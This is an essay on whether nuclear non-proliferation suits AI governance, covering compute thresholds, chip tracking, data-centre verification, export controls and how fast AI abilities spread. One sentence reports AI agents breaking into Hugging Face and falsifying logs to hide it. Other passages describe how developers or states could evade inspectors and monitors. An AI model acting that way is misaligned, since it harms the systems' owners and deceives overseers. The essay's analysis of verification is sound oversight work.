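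Safeguards work because a bomb needs a particular material that inspectors can measure. Many researchers doubt that AI has anything similar. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) gives three reasons.

Horowitz and Kahn first argue that AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important political use is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, and even armed forces will mostly use it for tasks such as analysing intelligence or planning maintenance. Horowitz and Kahn fear that a framework for AI modelled on nuclear controls would put too much emphasis on weapons and too little on economic benefits.

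Their next reason is that suppliers cannot withhold AI as they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. A trained model is software, which people can copy without limit and companies profit from distributing.

A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes how other governments treat that country. AI's value instead rises gradually with performance, like that of aircraft or engines. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

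Other critics point out that governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and they have had no shared shock like Hiroshima. This makes it hard to define an emergency. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a later article in the Indian newspaper *The Tribune*, points out that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas the United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident.

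Horowitz and Kahn propose building on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They argue that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from this more practical work. Such bodies suit companies that want to sell a product openly, but they would do much less to expose a government hiding a military project.

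The argument about withholding is weaker than it looks, because uranium ore is fairly common. Suppliers have mainly controlled the ability to enrich it, which only a few companies and governments have mastered. Advanced chips are similarly scarce because few companies can make them.

Some of the doubt about AI's dangers is also out of date. In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn were unsure whether the risk of AI helping unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction was real or hypothetical. That question is still open, but AI systems have since caused other kinds of harm. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the Hugging Face website in 2026 and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

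The critics' strongest argument is that AI has no identifiable dangerous product comparable to weapons-grade uranium. An inspector can measure uranium enrichment as a single number, and everyone knows that a large stock enriched to 90 percent could be used for bombs, but nobody has a comparable number for an AI model.

### What the comparison is good for

Defenders of the comparison reply that it can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology differ greatly. Backovsky and Bryson (2023), in *Going Nuclear?*, accept most of the differences but call the non-proliferation regime one of the most successful efforts to govern a new technology. They also reject the complaint that nuclear governance improved only after crises, arguing that no system can avoid every mistake and that learning from one is not a bad result. The tightening of inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme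 supports their argument, although Iraq might have built a bomb before then if it had not invaded Kuwait.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She found three uses of the comparison that do not require close similarity:

- It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and arms races, which researchers can adapt. Some of them combine the nuclear arms race with patent races to describe competition in AI.
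- It provides warnings. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that rivals will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead.
- It makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving up control of atomic energy.

Hatz also argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. With this she answers those who would drop the comparison altogether, but she concedes much of what Horowitz and Kahn say about copying nuclear institutions. Her sample also favours the comparison, since she included only works that used nuclear cases or theory to make recommendations about AI, and researchers who thought nuclear history irrelevant had little reason to write such works.

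### When governments can limit a dual-use technology

In one account from political science, whether arms control succeeds for a dual-use technology depends on two features of the technology. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armies and industries use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

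| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: treaties with little difficulty over civilian rockets | Warships: treaties checked mainly from outside |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspection | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: little or no agreement |

Governments could accept the close inspection that nuclear material requires because a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Only close inspection could have verified the ban on anti-satellite weapons discussed in the 1970s and 1980s, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Governments could not accept that inspection, as American officials feared it would expose their most sensitive military systems.

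Peaceful and military uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and wanted to inspect space-launch sites as well, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s its missiles were in hardened silos, while its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. Satellites could then distinguish them, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections. Hatz cites Hickey, who argues that engineers should design restricted AI systems to be easier to distinguish from permitted ones.

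AI as a whole is among the hardest technologies to control. A military model looks like a civilian one from outside, and an inspector who examined it closely might learn about many other systems. This suggests that governments would do better to restrict what people do with AI than to restrict AI itself. The United States and China have taken a small step of this kind. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. They did not put the agreement in writing, and neither side could easily check whether the other's officers had considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

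The historical evidence covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not components or means of production, so extending it to AI is a prediction. "AI" is also a very broad category. A rule covering only the training of frontier models, which companies do at a limited number of enormous sites, would be closer to the nuclear case. But those sites may also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, which would not want foreign inspectors near their data.

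### Comparing the parts

The nuclear comparison works better for some parts of AI than for others.

| Nuclear technology | AI | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Advanced chips | Scarce, physical and countable | Chips are not radioactive and do not end up in the finished product |
| Enrichment plant | Training cluster | Large, expensive and able to serve either purpose | No simple sample shows what a cluster has made |
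| Diversion to a weapon | Copying, fine-tuning or misusing a model | A peaceful product put to a dangerous use | The original stays in place, so nothing is missing |

Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from counting uranium, because chips do not become part of the model they are used to train. If inspectors can account for all of a country's enriched uranium and plutonium, they know that none of it is in a bomb. But a data centre could train a dangerous model and still have every chip in place at the next count. Inspectors would need a record of what the chips had done, which is more like a centrifuge's operating log than a list of uranium stocks.

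A training cluster also leaves less evidence than an enrichment plant. Particles from a plant can show, sometimes years later, that it enriched uranium above the declared level, whereas a cluster's operator can delete a model and its records.

The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is weakest when it comes to detecting diversion, the move from peaceful to dangerous use, because copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing for inspectors to find, and removing its safeguards takes too little computing to stand out. Governments could inspect the large projects that produce the most capable models, but they would have much more trouble checking what people do with a model after it is published.

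### Training-compute thresholds

Governments that want to regulate AI by size usually count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours such thresholds because regulators can measure the operations objectively and apply the thresholds before a dangerous ability appears.

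The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site.

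Inspectors can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic, a thousand of them would reach the banned level in about 12 days. Sixteen would need about two years, so the chip limit is a reasonable obstacle to the largest runs. But those 16 chips could pass the monitoring threshold uninspected in about a week.

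Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. A small model trained on biological data could be more useful to a weapons-maker than a much larger one trained to write advertisements. The compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling, so Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise any threshold, using tests to see when smaller training runs match the performance of older, larger ones.

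### Chip location and counting

A government could start with the simpler task of finding out where chips are. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips have gone where they should not. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspecting facilities, relying on statements from companies, or having chips signal their location.

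One way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a computer whose location is known. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several such computers in different places can narrow down the area. The chip must also prove its identity with a secret key, or a smuggler could have another machine answer for it.

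The industry disagrees about whether this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But the company later said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

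Much would depend on how officials wrote the rules. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill allowed "periodic" audits and did not require them to be random or unannounced. A data centre that knew the date could borrow chips or hide evidence. This point is sound, since nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits and random samples for the same reason. But the bill would still let the Commerce Department require surprise audits. Rehman also objects that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

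Even perfect location tracking would not show what a chip was doing or who was renting it. Tracking would also miss chips made in China and chips exported without the features that tracking requires. It is therefore a better check against smuggling than against dangerous training.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors who wanted to know what a data centre was doing would have to examine its work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the job into four parts. Inspectors must establish that:

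- declared models and outputs were produced as the developer claims;
- those models pass the agreed tests;
- the declared work accounts for all the computing at known data centres;
- nobody is running a large hidden data centre.

For the first part, a developer could keep its code, its data and copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would choose a stage at random, run it again on computers that both sides trusted, and compare the results. For the third, inspectors could use power meters or devices that record traffic between chips to estimate the total computing. If the declared work explained only 80 percent of it, the developer would have to account for the other 20 percent, which is the closest AI equivalent to material unaccounted for.

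Power readings alone would be easy to fake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a country could probably disguise forbidden work by imitating the power use and network activity of permitted work. Monitoring becomes more reliable if inspectors first get temporary access to the code, record what approved work looks like on the machines being monitored, and then watch for deviations.

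Inspectors also need ways to find hidden data centres. Satellites and trade records may reveal the large amounts of electricity and equipment these sites need, but other industries use large amounts too. Baker and colleagues therefore add three sources of evidence that depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little new technology and could start soon. They work best on projects with many employees, because a large staff is less likely to keep a secret than a small, loyal group.

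The RAND paper gives an optimistic account of what governments could eventually verify, but not of what they can verify now. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and a determined government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve several problems. Proposals such as O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" depend on these methods working. The methods also cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A smaller operation, such as hackers using a few copies of a stolen model, could fall within the margin of error and go undetected, as could a small theft of nuclear material from a large reprocessing plant.

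Protecting developers' secrets may be as hard as detection. An inspector who can rerun a developer's code might also steal it. Baker thinks this problem is manageable because the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear missile bases and let each other's inspectors in. But those inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles, and did not need to see the designs. AI inspectors would need equipment that could check code and data without revealing either to them.

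### Capability tests

Testing a finished model assesses danger more directly than counting chips or operations. Evaluators ask the model to find flaws in software, plan a biological experiment or carry out a long task alone, and compare its results with those of experts. They may also try to get past its safeguards. These tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a poor result does not prove that the ability is absent, because the evaluators may not have found the right way to ask.

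Al Ramiah and colleagues add that evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. Baker and colleagues describe further gaps in testing only the public version of a model. A developer could keep a more dangerous model for its own use, or recognise the inspectors' accounts and give them a safer model. Even if inspectors tested the real public version, they would not learn how the developer had trained it. To close these gaps, inspectors would need to know which models existed and confirm that they were testing the right one, which would again require checks at the data centre.

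In the United States, outside tests of AI models still depend on the developers' cooperation. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that calls for independent audits or evaluations but creates no enforceable duty. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports doubts about whether the government could verify on its own that the companies' models are safe.

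### First steps towards international checks

Leaders from 20 countries and the European Union have asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards for frontier AI and verify compliance, according to The Tribune. The United States and China did not sign the appeal, but researchers from both countries have started to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two governments could check and the limits of those checks.

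Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly later if they want to. Nuclear inspection grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. For AI, the planned channel for reporting incidents could be a start, although it would depend on honest reporting by each side. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, says that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share with each other.

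## How long can suppliers of chips and models keep control?

An inspection system that starts small and grows, as Baker recommends for AI, could take many years to build. Suppliers can require inspections only while buyers have no other source, because a government that makes its own chips or downloads a good enough model can refuse them. Chip suppliers may keep their advantage for many years, but the developer of a new model may lose its advantage within months.

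### Who makes AI chips in late 2026

An AI chip depends on four industries. Engineers design the circuits, and a factory prints them on silicon using lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The factory or a partner then mounts the processor beside its high-bandwidth memory. The shares below are approximate industry figures.

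| Step | Main suppliers | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly 100% together, with SK Hynix over half in 2025 |
| AI chip design, by computing power | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD (United States) | Over 90% together, with Nvidia about 60% in early 2026 |

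A chipmaker needs all four, so lacking any one of them can delay production. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China.

Ownership of the finished chips is almost as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses a different method, which draws on customs records and includes the chips China makes. It finds that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 went to China and 72 percent to the United States.

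### What China can make for itself

Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to make fine patterns through repeated exposures on older equipment, which is slower and spoils more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported in May 2026 that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips that year, and that this would probably fall short of demand.

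Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei's target would equal about 375,000 H100s. Measured by computing power, Epoch AI puts Huawei's total output for 2026 at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and it expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Memory is the main obstacle. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, because Nvidia's output is growing quickly.

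Huawei accepts part of this assessment. In October 2026 its chairman Eric Xu claimed that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report. He conceded that they are less powerful and that Huawei cannot make enough even for Chinese customers. He argued that a weaker chip with a guaranteed supply is worth more to China than a better one that a foreign government can withhold. Huawei tries to make up for its chips' weakness by connecting very large numbers of them. But Epoch AI estimates that its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

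Forecasts of when China will catch up differ by several years. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology research firm Futurum Group, predicts that China will become independent in AI processors by 2027 or 2028, and in an advanced generation of memory by 2028. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A prototype is also a long way from a factory that can make millions of good chips, so Epoch AI's slower forecast seems more likely.

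### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain because successful smugglers leave few records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling using evidence from both sellers and buyers.

To estimate smuggling from the export end, Epoch AI adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left the legal supply chain in 2024 and 2025. The total is nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a more powerful chip as several H100s. About half come from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Epoch AI then allows for undetected cases by assuming investigators notice about a quarter of all smuggling. For its estimate from the Chinese end, it multiplies the number of illegal sellers by the number of chips each is likely to handle.

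The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the second gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A total of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and more than Huawei planned to add with its main chip in 2026.

Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. Egan's institute, CNAS (2025), estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI took part of its method from this work. Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

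### Licensed H200s

The US decision to allow H200 sales had less effect than either side expected. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 advanced chips for China, but in July its export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that "very few" H200s had been shipped, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

By then Beijing was the main obstacle to large imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve them. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use H200s only for training and to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

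Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out that this figure covers the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping any of these chips to China, but did not explain why.

Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. The high price shows a shortage, but American controls cannot be its only cause, because Beijing is holding back 600,000 chips.

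### Have the controls slowed China?

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations defends the controls and argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. The best evidence for his side is the difference in computing power. Chinese companies asked to import 3.4 million advanced chips in six months, so without controls they would probably have bought millions more than they did.

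Chinese developers have also complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in a remark quoted by Egan that his company had never lacked money and that the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips". SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still answered most users' requests on Western hardware.

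The opposing case is that the controls gave China a reason to replace American chips and gave Huawei a captive market. Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, a newsletter article, argues that Washington tightened and loosened the rules so often that Beijing learned not to depend on it. Huawei's AI chip revenue was heading for about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had optimised for Huawei's chips. Chinese models have also stayed close to American ones. DeepSeek's R1 came out little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well.

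China might have sought independence even without export controls. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China's policies already restrict foreign companies as Chinese ones improve. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy from Huawei, but they also kept Huawei from getting the machines and memory it needs to supply those companies.

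On balance, the controls have limited how much computing power China has. Their effect on its best models looks much smaller, although it is hard to measure. The H200 episode also shows a limit on chips as a bargaining tool, since Washington can hardly demand much in exchange for a chip that Beijing would rather do without.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A country that cannot train a frontier model can wait for someone to publish one nearly as good. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, on an index that combines many tests. The UK AI Security Institute's report on AI trends, published that December, put the gap at four to eight months. Both figures are for general ability, and the gap could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. Some developers also tune their models to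 do well on public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

On these figures, a company that holds back a new ability, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, gives others months rather than years to repair their software. The gap would grow if the main Chinese developers chose to stop publishing their models.

Developers cannot recall a published model, because users keep and share the copies they download. Later safety improvements reach only the users who choose to install them. Some developers also publish compressed versions and instructions for running their models on private machines. Gomes notes that Alibaba did this for its Qwen3.5 models, released in February 2026.

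The largest open models still need powerful servers to run. DeepSeek V4's weights contain up to a trillion numbers, which at one byte each fill about a terabyte of memory. That takes one or two servers with eight H200 chips each. Most individuals can't afford this, but a government, a company or a well-funded criminal group easily can.

Suppliers can also lose exclusive control of hosted models through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Egan reports that many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how for R1, gained either through distillation or through informal conversations between engineers. A provider can look for customers who seem to be collecting answers for training, but any answers it sells reveal something about how its model responds.

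### Falling compute needs

Even without a published model or distillation, latecomers need less computing than the first developer did, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train. By Egan's figure, the computing needed halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. A 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues reached the same figure, with a 95 percent range from 5 to 14 months. Some later estimates put the decline at several times that rate.

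For a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today, the table gives the compute needed to reach the same ability later, at four rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

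At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, the original run would take about 11,600 H100s for 100 days. That number would fall to 143 after four years at the threefold rate, or to 45 after two years at the sixteenfold rate. Both are far below the roughly 750 H100s at which the American rule on remote access starts to apply. Smugglers could also supply that many easily, since one company in Epoch AI's list of cases moved 1,776 H100s.

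At the sixteenfold rate, the computation needed to train a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10^24 in 20 months. At the slowest rate in the table, this would take nearly eight years.

These rates are uncertain. Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text, which may improve faster or slower than dangerous abilities such as designing a pathogen. Some methods save a lot of computing in very large runs but little in small ones, so a small group may benefit less than the averages suggest. The pace could also slow once researchers have found the easiest improvements.

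### Why a lead can last when control of an ability does not

The progress that helps latecomers also helps the leader, who can use the better methods with more chips. A supplier can therefore stay ahead indefinitely but still lose control of each ability as latecomers acquire it.

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the laggard, both multiply their compute by g each year, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e each year. If both use the same methods and spend the same share of their compute on training, the laggard reaches each ability ln R / ln(g × e) years after the leader.

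Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With that growth and a threefold yearly fall in compute needs, the results are:

| Leader's advantage in computing | Laggard's delay |
|---|---|
| 7 times, roughly the United States over China | About 1 year |
| 10 times | About 14 months |
| 100 times | About 2 years and 3 months |

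The delay stays the same as long as the leader's advantage does. But even a hundredfold advantage gives the leader little more than two years of exclusive control over any one ability. The actual gap between o1 and R1 was shorter than the calculated delay, partly because following a method that someone else has already shown to work takes fewer resources. A leader could lengthen the delay by keeping its methods secret.

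The value of such a lead depends on the danger. In a military rivalry, having the best system may matter most, so a lasting lead would be valuable. For a weapon that a terrorist group could make with an AI model of fixed ability, a supplier's lead mainly gives time to prepare defences. A narrow lead also makes bargaining harder, since in Stafford and Trager's model a laggard close enough behind would rather race than accept a deal.

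### How quickly enrichment spread

Nuclear suppliers had much longer. By a rough count, 15 states had run an enrichment plant, alone or with partners, as of 2010. That was 65 years after the first American plants made material for a bomb, so a new state joined the list about every four or five years.

| Main route | States | When they began enriching |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly their own research | United States, Britain, France, South Africa, Japan, Argentina, Brazil, India | 1940s to 1980s |
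| Their own research, helped by spies | Soviet Union | 1940s |
| Another government's direct help | China, from the Soviet Union | 1960s |
| A joint project | Netherlands, West Germany | 1970s |
| Designs that A. Q. Khan took or sold | Pakistan, Iran, North Korea | 1970s to 2000s |

The categories overlap. South Africa's method resembled a German one, for example, and Brazil bought West German technology before its navy developed centrifuges. The list excludes Iraq because it had made only small amounts of enriched uranium by 1991, and Libya because it gave up its programme before it had a working plant.

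More than half of these states relied mainly on their own engineers, so suppliers could delay them but had little chance of stopping them. Weak demand also helped slow the spread. Most governments with reactors found it cheaper to import fuel, and many did not want a bomb. AI is useful to almost every industry, so more governments and companies will try to get around a supplier's refusal.

Enrichment became easier with centrifuges, which need about a fiftieth of the electricity of the early American method of pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Centrifuge plants were also smaller and used less power, so they were easier to hide, which helped Pakistan and Iran. But this improvement took about 30 years to reach commercial use, an average efficiency gain of roughly 14 percent a year, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by about two-thirds each year.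 The amount of enriched uranium in a bomb changed much less.

Chipmaking resembles uranium enrichment more than AI models do. The machines are extremely hard to build, a newcomer needs years of practice to run them well, and China has worked on the problem for more than a decade with only partial success. Chip suppliers may therefore have until the 2030s to agree on conditions and develop ways to check compliance. A supplier that tried to withhold one particular AI ability would probably keep control of it for less than three years. By comparison, the IAEA took 40 years from its founding to reach the Additional Protocol.
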